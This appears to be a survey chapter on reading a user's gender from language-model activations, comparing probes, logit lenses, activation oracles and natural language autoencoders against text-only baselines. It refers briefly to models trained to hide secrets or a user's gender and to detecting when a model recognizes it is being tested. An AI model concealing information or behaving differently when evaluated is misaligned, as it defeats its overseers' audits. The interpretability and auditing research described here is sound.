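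Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs score considerably higher on this test than other designs. A likely reason is that these SAEs have a lower absorption rate. If the feature for "Lily" also contains the direction for "female", the classifier can still identify Lily as a woman when the general female feature is off.

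## Asking a language model what an activation contains

An SAE feature is hard to use until someone has described it, and the description may be wrong. A verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation directly. Its description isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, so it can mention attributes that nobody thought to label. But it can also write a fluent sentence about a user's gender when the activation contains nothing about it.

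### Readers that need no training

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, compares an activation from a middle layer with the model's output vectors, as if the activation came from the last layer. As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines it, the lens returns the k tokens with the highest scores:

LLₖ(h) = topₖ(W norm(h))

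Here h is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix of output vectors.

For gender, comparing two words is more useful than reading a list. The lens's log-odds of "female" over "male" are a projection of the rescaled activation onto the difference between the two words' output vectors, as with "queen" and "king". So the logit lens is a linear readout whose direction comes from the model's own weights and needs no training. It works best where the next word should be a gender, such as at the end of "I think the gender of this user is".

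The lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the last layer, but directions often change with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, which corrects for this by first multiplying h by a matrix J. J describes how a small change to an activation at h's layer changes the final activations, on average over many texts.

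Both lenses return single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example where a model has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens lists only "black", in eighth place. The lenses would have the same problem with "non-binary" in a model that splits the word into several tokens.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, can produce whole phrases. The researcher writes a second prompt with a placeholder token, puts the saved activation in the placeholder's position, and lets the same model continue the text. However, Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar associations with words in the second prompt can override the information in the activation. If the prompt mentions a nurse, for example, the model might continue with "she" whatever the activation contains.

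### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. The researchers collected activations from conversations in which a system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start, told the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They paired these activations with questions about the assistant and answers that follow from the system prompt, then trained the model on these examples.

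Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce used the same approach for attributes of the user in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They trained readers for two sizes of Llama 3.1. On real conversations from the PRISM dataset, their reader got the user's gender right 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. The gain is small and the score is low, but real conversations often contain little evidence of gender, as the probes on real chats also showed.

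An activation oracle is a LatentQA reader that has trained on a wider range of tasks, so that it can answer questions unlike those in its training data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the open models, the oracle is a copy of the target model, which is the model under study, plus a small set of extra trained weights. To ask whether a user is a woman, a researcher would do the following:

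1. Run the conversation through the target model and save the activations of, say, three tokens at layer 18.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder per activation and the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is the user a woman?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle process the rest of the prompt and answer.

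The addition in step 3 rescales v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives h′ = (3, 9). Using v = (0, 0.2) would give the same result. The oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length, so it can accept activations from layers whose typical lengths differ greatly. Pan and colleagues replaced h with v instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

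The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens come before or after this? |

The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. Adding it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Training Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100, a data-center processor. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 90 processor-hours on the newer H200.

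Gender is already in the training data. One of the seven classification datasets, with 48,000 examples, has questions such as "Am I reading about a male person here?" after a sentence about a comic book writer. An oracle's answer about gender therefore depends partly on labeled examples, as a probe's does. Those labels describe the person in the text, though, so a question about the user relies on the oracle applying what it learned to a different person. (A later section reports how well oracles recover a user's gender from models trained to conceal it.)

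Training matters much more than the choice between LatentQA and an oracle. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained and tested several readers on the same short texts, using the last token's activation from Llama 3.1 8B. The readers answered one question about each text's general meaning and one about a detail, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

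| Reader | General meaning | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Their own method first rebuilds the text from the activation, without seeing a question, and a separate model then answers from the rebuilt text. A researcher can read that text to check whether a wrong answer came from the rebuilding or the answering. The last row probably makes the method look better than it is, because the model that scored the answers also supplied the rewards during training. But in a separate test on clinical summaries, with a different judge, the method invented patients' names far less often than the question-answering readers did.

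### From an answer to a score

An oracle's "Yes" can't be ranked against another "Yes", so it gives no AUROC. The probabilities behind the answer can. If P(yes) and P(no) are the oracle's probabilities for the first word of its answer, the score is

s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose we ask the oracle "Is the user a woman?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest going to other words. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The log-odds are ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10, which play the same role as w · x + b in a linear probe.

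If the researcher then asks "Is the user a man?" about the same activation, and "Yes" gets 0.40 and "No" 0.20, the oracle has given "Yes" the higher probability both times, so part of the 0.75 comes from a bias towards that word. Averaging the two log-odds for "woman" removes a constant bias of this kind and gives (1.10 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.20, or a score of about 0.55. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which the researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapped the two options and averaged the results.

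Rewording a question can also change the results, even when it shouldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction, though training these oracles on a single narrow dataset probably made the problem worse. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their tests on models trained to keep a secret, and kept the one that did better on validation data. For gender, a researcher could average over about ten phrasings, and should check that each one makes clear whose gender it means. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked "What gender is most likely being referred to?", which in a chat about a nurse could mean the nurse or the user.

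A confidence score of 0.75 is useful as a probability only if about 75% of the answers given that score are correct. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, using models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. They compared five confidence measures on four oracles, whose free-text answers were correct between 17% and 65% of the time.

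The best method was to give the oracle each of the 20 possible words and compare their probabilities. This also made the answers more accurate, more than doubling accuracy in one case. In free text, vague words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer, and "she", "female" and "a woman" would presumably take it from one another. If the possible answers aren't known, the researcher can sample 20 answers and use the share that agree as a measure of confidence. Asking the oracle to state its confidence was useless. One oracle reported 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one, and on average it reported higher confidence when it was wrong.

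Gender suits the first method because it has few options. But every model in this test had a secret word, so the results don't show whether the score stays near 0.5 when an activation contains no information about gender. Checking this requires a separate test on texts by users who have given no hint of their gender.

Oracles may guess so readily because of their training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) traces much of the vagueness and guessing to the LatentQA data, in which the activation often doesn't contain the answer to the question, so the oracle learns to make one up. The paper proposes instead splitting a model's written reasoning in two. Another model then writes a question about the second half that the first half's activations could plausibly answer but the first half's text could not. Further fine-tuning can also leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts.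 A later section discusses this problem, the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

### Natural language autoencoders

Asking a language model a question about an activation can lead it to guess. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need a question. An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder, except that its code is a paragraph of English.

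It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

with all activations scaled to length one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70.

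When trained from scratch, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as a token. For a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would probably be attending to at each point. They then train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this step, the fraction of variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4.

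The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. If "a nurse ends a shift" gives an error of 0.30 and "a nurse ends her shift" gives 0.24, the second becomes more likely, and descriptions start to mention gender in similar contexts. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it was after the warm start. The fraction of variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

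An NLA mentions gender only when that helps rebuild the activation, just as an SAE learns a gender feature only if the feature helps with reconstruction. A description that doesn't mention gender is weak evidence that the activation contains no gender information, because the description has limited room and the reconstruction misses 20–40% of the variance.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, while a linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in the activation.

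### What the descriptions reveal about users

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what the activation ought to contain. The earlier finding that descriptions mention users' gender and occupation comes from these tests. Scores rose during training in all five settings, though sometimes only slightly. On the classification test, for example, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model that could read the whole text would probably do well in all five settings, so the scores are more useful for comparing NLAs than for judging whether an NLA is needed.

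One of their case studies resembles what an auditor of gender bias would look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was really Russian, before anything in the message pointed that way. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They studied five such conversations, each with a different language, and in all five the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the user was secretly Russian, and a "Yes" would have been weaker evidence because the question suggests the answer.

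*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured how well NLA descriptions reveal facts about a text's author. The facts were the age group of bloggers, the native language of people writing essays in English, and the period in which a book was written. Qwen3-8B was given either the text or descriptions of four to eight of the activations it produced while reading the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information about authors that it doesn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when both had only the text, so a stronger model could find the information there. The blog collection also records each author's gender, which would make it easy to repeat the test for gender.

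To get a gender score from an NLA, a researcher can run the verbalizer on many tokens and have another model sort the descriptions into "woman", "man" and "no gender mentioned". The share of descriptions that mention a woman is a safer score than whether any of them does. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mention a woman, independently of one another, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 descriptions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an "any description" rule to measure whether a model recognized that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens per conversation and counted the model as recognizing the test if at least one description mentioned it. They call this rule arbitrary and recommend using it only to compare sets of conversations.

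### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives three wrong names, first calling him Kristopher Ellis, then giving his last name as Scott Gellell, and then calling him Tracy Ellzell, but it does convey that the text is about a man's real name.

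Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and had another model check each one against the text. About 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. Gender could be part of a theme or a detail, since "a woman writing about her divorce" is close to a theme and "his colleague Maria" is a detail.

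Repetition is another useful check. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that also appeared at earlier tokens were more often true. This check is weaker for gender than for invented names because neighboring activations share much of their content. If the model has assumed from a stereotype that the user is a woman, the same mistake can appear in all ten descriptions. That would still be a useful finding in a bias audit, because the audit is about what the model assumes.

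They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

Oracles also produce made-up claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find harder to spot than those from an NLA. For example, when they asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks in a certain way, it produced a confident explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can produce a plausible explanation from whatever the question mentions. With an NLA, a researcher can at least compare the description with the original text and discount the parts that are obviously wrong.

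Lek and colleagues tested the descriptions produced by the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims, and these claims took up more than half of each description on average. Still, a model given only the description could classify properties of the text, such as topic, sentiment and tense, with 79–86% accuracy. It also picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

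The rate of unsupported claims is high partly because the standard is strict. If a chat never mentions that the user is a man but the description does, the claim counts as unsupported, even though it is correct and is what an auditor wants to know. The standard suits names and quotations better than inferred attributes.

They also trained new NLAs and found that unsupported claims and poor writing became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the fraction of variance explained. Both the index and the variance explained rise during training, so a strong correlation would be expected even if neither caused the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same while writing quality fell.

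### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabeling of an NLA's descriptions leaves all reconstruction scores unchanged, so no such score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "man" for every woman and "woman" for every man, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as good, but every statement about gender would be wrong.

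The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, because the verbalizer begins with ordinary English and the penalty limits how far it drifts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. These checks would not detect swapped genders, since a description that wrongly says "woman" is still wrong when translated as "femme". Swapped genders would show up if the descriptions were compared with a few dozen texts in which the genders are known.

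More seriously, a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards a description only for identifying the activation. The names invented for Jonn Hart were false, but they may have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the text was about somebody's real name.

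Denamganaï tested how much this matters with about 95 real conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two claims. A rival might, for example, change a female nurse to a male one. A judge had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. The score is the judge's improvement over guessing, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If guessing gave 25% accuracy, for example, a score of 12% would mean 34% accuracy.

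| What the judge read | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 92–100% |
| NLA description | 12% (Qwen), about 25% (Gemma) |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens | At most 7% |

Identifying the right conversation was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore contain enough to show which conversation an activation came from, but often not enough to settle a particular fact about that conversation. The oracle was at a disadvantage because it received a single general request and was never asked about the disputed claim, whereas someone who wants to know only the user's gender would ask for it directly.

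Denamganaï also tested for a fact about the model itself, whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor who finds no mention of gender in a set of descriptions should therefore train a probe before concluding that the model did not use it.

The best way to answer these criticisms is to edit a description and test whether the model's output changes to match. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the related words to match. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation.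 This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The same method could produce a gender direction from one edited sentence, by changing "a woman asking for advice" to "a man asking for advice".

Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection but argue that this doesn't settle what the activation represents. They make a similar point about tests of whether a model recognizes an evaluation, since a measure that responds to artificial-sounding prompts would give the same results. An activation that seems to represent gender might instead represent a topic, such as camping, or a writing style. Placebo pairs that change the topic and keep the gender fixed can help rule this out for NLA descriptions, as they do for a difference of means.

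### More accurate and cheaper descriptions

Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help. Bazzani and Mossing finished training their NLAs with 50 extra steps in which a language model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalized those that were verifiably false. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLAs got worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also does not reward or penalize claims about unstated gender, because the text can neither confirm nor refute them.

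Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is true and informative, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and the verbalizer is not rewarded. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, so ruling out two directions helps. In all three models they tried, this kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

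Training an NLA for longer can lower some of its scores. Bazzani and Mossing found that every score improved quickly over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the score for bloggers' ages stayed about the same, but some others fell, including the one for a book's historical period, even as reconstruction kept improving. Anyone using an NLA to read gender should use labeled texts to compare versions from several stages of training instead of assuming that the last one is the best.

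Researchers can avoid most of the computation by choosing which tokens to describe. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token of conversations that involved attacks on a model, lies or secret words. They then trained a simple classifier to pick promising tokens based on the layout of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers between turns. On three of the four datasets, describing only the best 5% of tokens succeeded about 96% as often as describing all of them. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions named a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than anywhere else. The start of the reply is also a sensible place to look first for a user's gender, because the model has processed the whole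 message by then and is about to respond.

A verbalizer can also describe the difference between two activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those of copies trained to keep a secret word. For most of the copies, the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word. A researcher could also give an NLA the difference between the mean activations for women's and men's texts. If the description mentioned nursing or recipes as well as women, the texts would probably need better matching.

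## Checking the score against what the text alone reveals

A readout of gender can score well just because the answer is in the text. If a user writes "As a mother of two, I need a cheap holiday", a program that counts words can learn to associate "mother" with women without using a language model. A probe on the same message may detect only a trace of that word in the last token's activation.

The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more evidence about the user than the text does. But the model may use associations learned in training, such as Connor usually being a man's name, or combine several faint hints. To measure what this adds, a researcher needs a text-only baseline, which is the score of a simple classifier that uses the text and no activations. The usual classifier is a logistic regression trained on counts of words, pairs of words and short runs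 of letters, with less weight on those that appear in many texts (TF-IDF).

### Placing a score between a baseline and a ceiling

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes putting every probe score on a scale that starts at the baseline:

normalized score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best score that any method could reach from the whole text. The rescaled score is 0 for a probe that does no better than the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling for gender in most datasets, so the table below sets the ceiling to 1.

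| Probe's score | Baseline | Calculation | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.01 / 0.03 | −0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.43 |

Raising the baseline by five points lowers the weaker probe's adjusted score by only 0.07. For the probe at 0.96, the same rise lowers the adjusted score from 0.50 to −0.33, because there is so little room above the baseline. Five points is also about the width of the 95% interval around a baseline measured on a few hundred texts. When scores are near the maximum, it is better to check whether the probe's raw score lies inside that interval.

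Setting the ceiling to 1 can make a probe look worse than it is, since some texts contain no hint of gender. Using a weak text classifier to set the ceiling can make the probe look better than it is. Asking a strong language model to infer gender from the texts gives a rough ceiling, but this can also be too low. For example, GPT-4 matched 93% of the gender labels in the dashboard conversations, one percentage point less than the best probe.

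The ceiling matters most when a probe's score drops on new data. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, a task where both the ceiling and the baseline can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the share of variance a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information, and the model captured about the same share of it as before. Gender probes that do badly on real chats may do so because those chats contain less information about gender.

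### The dashboard conversations again

Garg also computed text-only baselines for the role-played conversations behind the chatbot dashboard, using a classifier based on single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
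| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's score falls within the baseline's interval, and every control probe's score is below the baseline's score. The baseline scored about as high (0.91–0.98) when the classifier was given only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the imagined users write.

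For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90, which Garg takes as a sign that the classifier relies partly on the writing model's style. That explanation is doubtful for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on the Llama conversations alone also reached only 0.77, so changing the training source hardly affected accuracy. The Llama conversations may reveal the user's gender less often, or there may be too few of them to train on. Either way, they are the best place to test a gender probe, because a baseline of 0.77 leaves room for the probe to do better.

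Garg concludes that the scores on these conversations "neither establish nor rule out" an internal representation of the user. Because the conversations were meant to show the attribute, a probe could score no higher than a word counter even if the model represented gender very well. The result also doesn't affect the steering experiments, which are separate evidence.

### Scores that text alone can't explain

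Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 study of true and false statements holds up much better. They reported that a probe trained on one kind of statement could recognize true statements of another kind. But some of their data are as easy to classify from wording alone as the dashboard conversations. Garg found that the wording of statements like "Ninety-two is larger than fifteen" predicts whether they are true with 97–99% accuracy, since a number that starts with "ninety" is larger than most others.

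That trick doesn't help to judge whether a Spanish word has been translated correctly. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on translations, its accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same test, which gives a normalized score of (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

Transfer doesn't always work this well. Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The text classifier scored 0.00 because every pattern it had learned now predicted the wrong answer. The probes that transferred well had been trained on statements together with their opposites. For gender, this suggests including training texts in which the usual cues are wrong, such as men asking about recipes.

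In the closest equivalent for gender, a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, probes trained on stated gender also worked on first names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probes' readings for things a user might mention, such as foods, sports and vehicles, with a survey of 398 people in the US. For GPT-OSS, the probe and the survey agreed on which of two items was more feminine for 76–92% of pairs, depending on the category. A word-counting baseline could only guess on these items, as it would on the names. But a baseline with access to a census table of names would probably match the probe on names, so that result shows that the model associates names with genders, not that it can pick up subtle signs of gender.

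The baseline should include whatever information the researcher doesn't want to credit to the model. For the Othello model, Garg's strongest baseline used which player placed each disc but ignored later flips. It was 80% accurate, better than a linear probe for black and white (74%) but far worse than one for "mine" and "yours" (99%). Garg recommends reporting several baselines of increasing strength. For gender, the first could use explicit words, the next could add names, and the last could add jobs and topics. If the probe's advantage disappears when names are added, the probe was probably relying on names.

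Activations clearly beat word counts on some attributes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from activations and 0.83 from text, where word counts miss that phrases like "not bad" are praise. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best of several kinds of word-count classifier still did significantly worse than the probe on new datasets. The text baseline needs enough training data, however. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier for toxic language scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500.

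Two classifiers with the same score can also make different mistakes. If a probe and a text baseline both reach 0.92, a third classifier given both the activations and the word counts might reach 0.96. The activations would then contain something the word counts lack, even though the normalized score is zero. Garg ran this test on Othello. Adding activations to the no-flips baseline improved accuracy by 18 points for "mine" and "yours" but didn't improve it for black and white.

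### Control tasks with random labels

A good score can also come from the probe memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. A probe can only learn random tags by memorizing them word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

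| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, narrowed from 1,000 units to 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorizing, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

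A control task for gender must assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as a name. If each text got its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on the test texts. Van Koevering and Field's probe reached an accuracy of 0.717 on the gender of 20 names that appeared in both the training and test data. To check whether the probe had memorized the names, a researcher could split them into two random groups of ten and train a new probe to tell the groups apart. If the new probe also scored about 0.7, memorization could explain the original result.

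Another version shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish between activations from which a model recovered on a question and those where it failed. Success rates varied by position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their shuffled versions, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average. For gender, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each topic. Texts about nursing would keep the same share of female labels, so a probe that relied on topic alone would do as well as before.

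*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity, arguing that the random task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that it rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but comparing it across models or layers is riskier.

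### Does a verbalizer need the activations?

Counting words is too weak a baseline for a verbalizer, because a verbalizer is itself a language model. A fairer baseline gives the same language model the original text and the same question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025). They define privileged information as anything a researcher can learn from a model's activations but not from prompting it.

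They used a common test in which the text mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name its currency. Averaged over six kinds of fact, these were the accuracies:

| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, from the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The reader without activations did as well or better. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, then had a language model answer questions from the rebuilt text. This method matched LatentQA on most kinds of fact. A good score on this test therefore can't rule out that verbalizers work by rebuilding the text, though the result doesn't prove that they do. For example, a verbalizer that correctly calls a user a woman may have recovered the word "mother" from the activations and inferred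 the gender itself.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of invented people with a country, a favorite food and drink, and preferred music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people but didn't show them to the verbalizer. The target then received a prompt with a person's name, and the verbalizer had to report the person's attributes from the activations. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another the researchers had shuffled them, and in a third both names and attributes were made up. The results for country were typical of the LatentQA reader's problem:

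| Version | From the text | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA scores well only when names are a clue to the attributes. When the attributes were shuffled to remove that clue, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, so it was mostly inferring them from names. A verbalizer that reports "woman" for a user called Maria could also be relying on the name.

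Li and colleagues then reversed the setup by teaching the verbalizer, but not the target, about the made-up people. LatentQA still gave the "right" answer about them 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of these answers, but probably not a rate of 45%.

### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this challenge in their paper on activation oracles. The original PersonaQA data weren't public, so they made their own version, with 100 people and shuffled attributes. They gave the target model the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about that person. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

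With shuffled attributes, guessing from the name shouldn't help, so the oracles do seem to extract something that exists only in the target's weights. It is unclear how good 14% is, since linear probes reached only about 25% on a related dataset by Li and colleagues. The target models' recall was also inconsistent. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not have been in the activations for the oracle to find. The 35% isn't evidence that the oracle's broader training helped, because every training mixture did about equally well on Claude.

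Later tests on other tasks were less encouraging. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published *current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave a model math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and took 54 neutral snippets of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in either case. An oracle that read the model's state should have responded differently to the same words in the two contexts. The oracle they tested gave the same classification for 53 of the 54. On topics that Chinese models censor, oracles sometimes revealed more when they received no activations.

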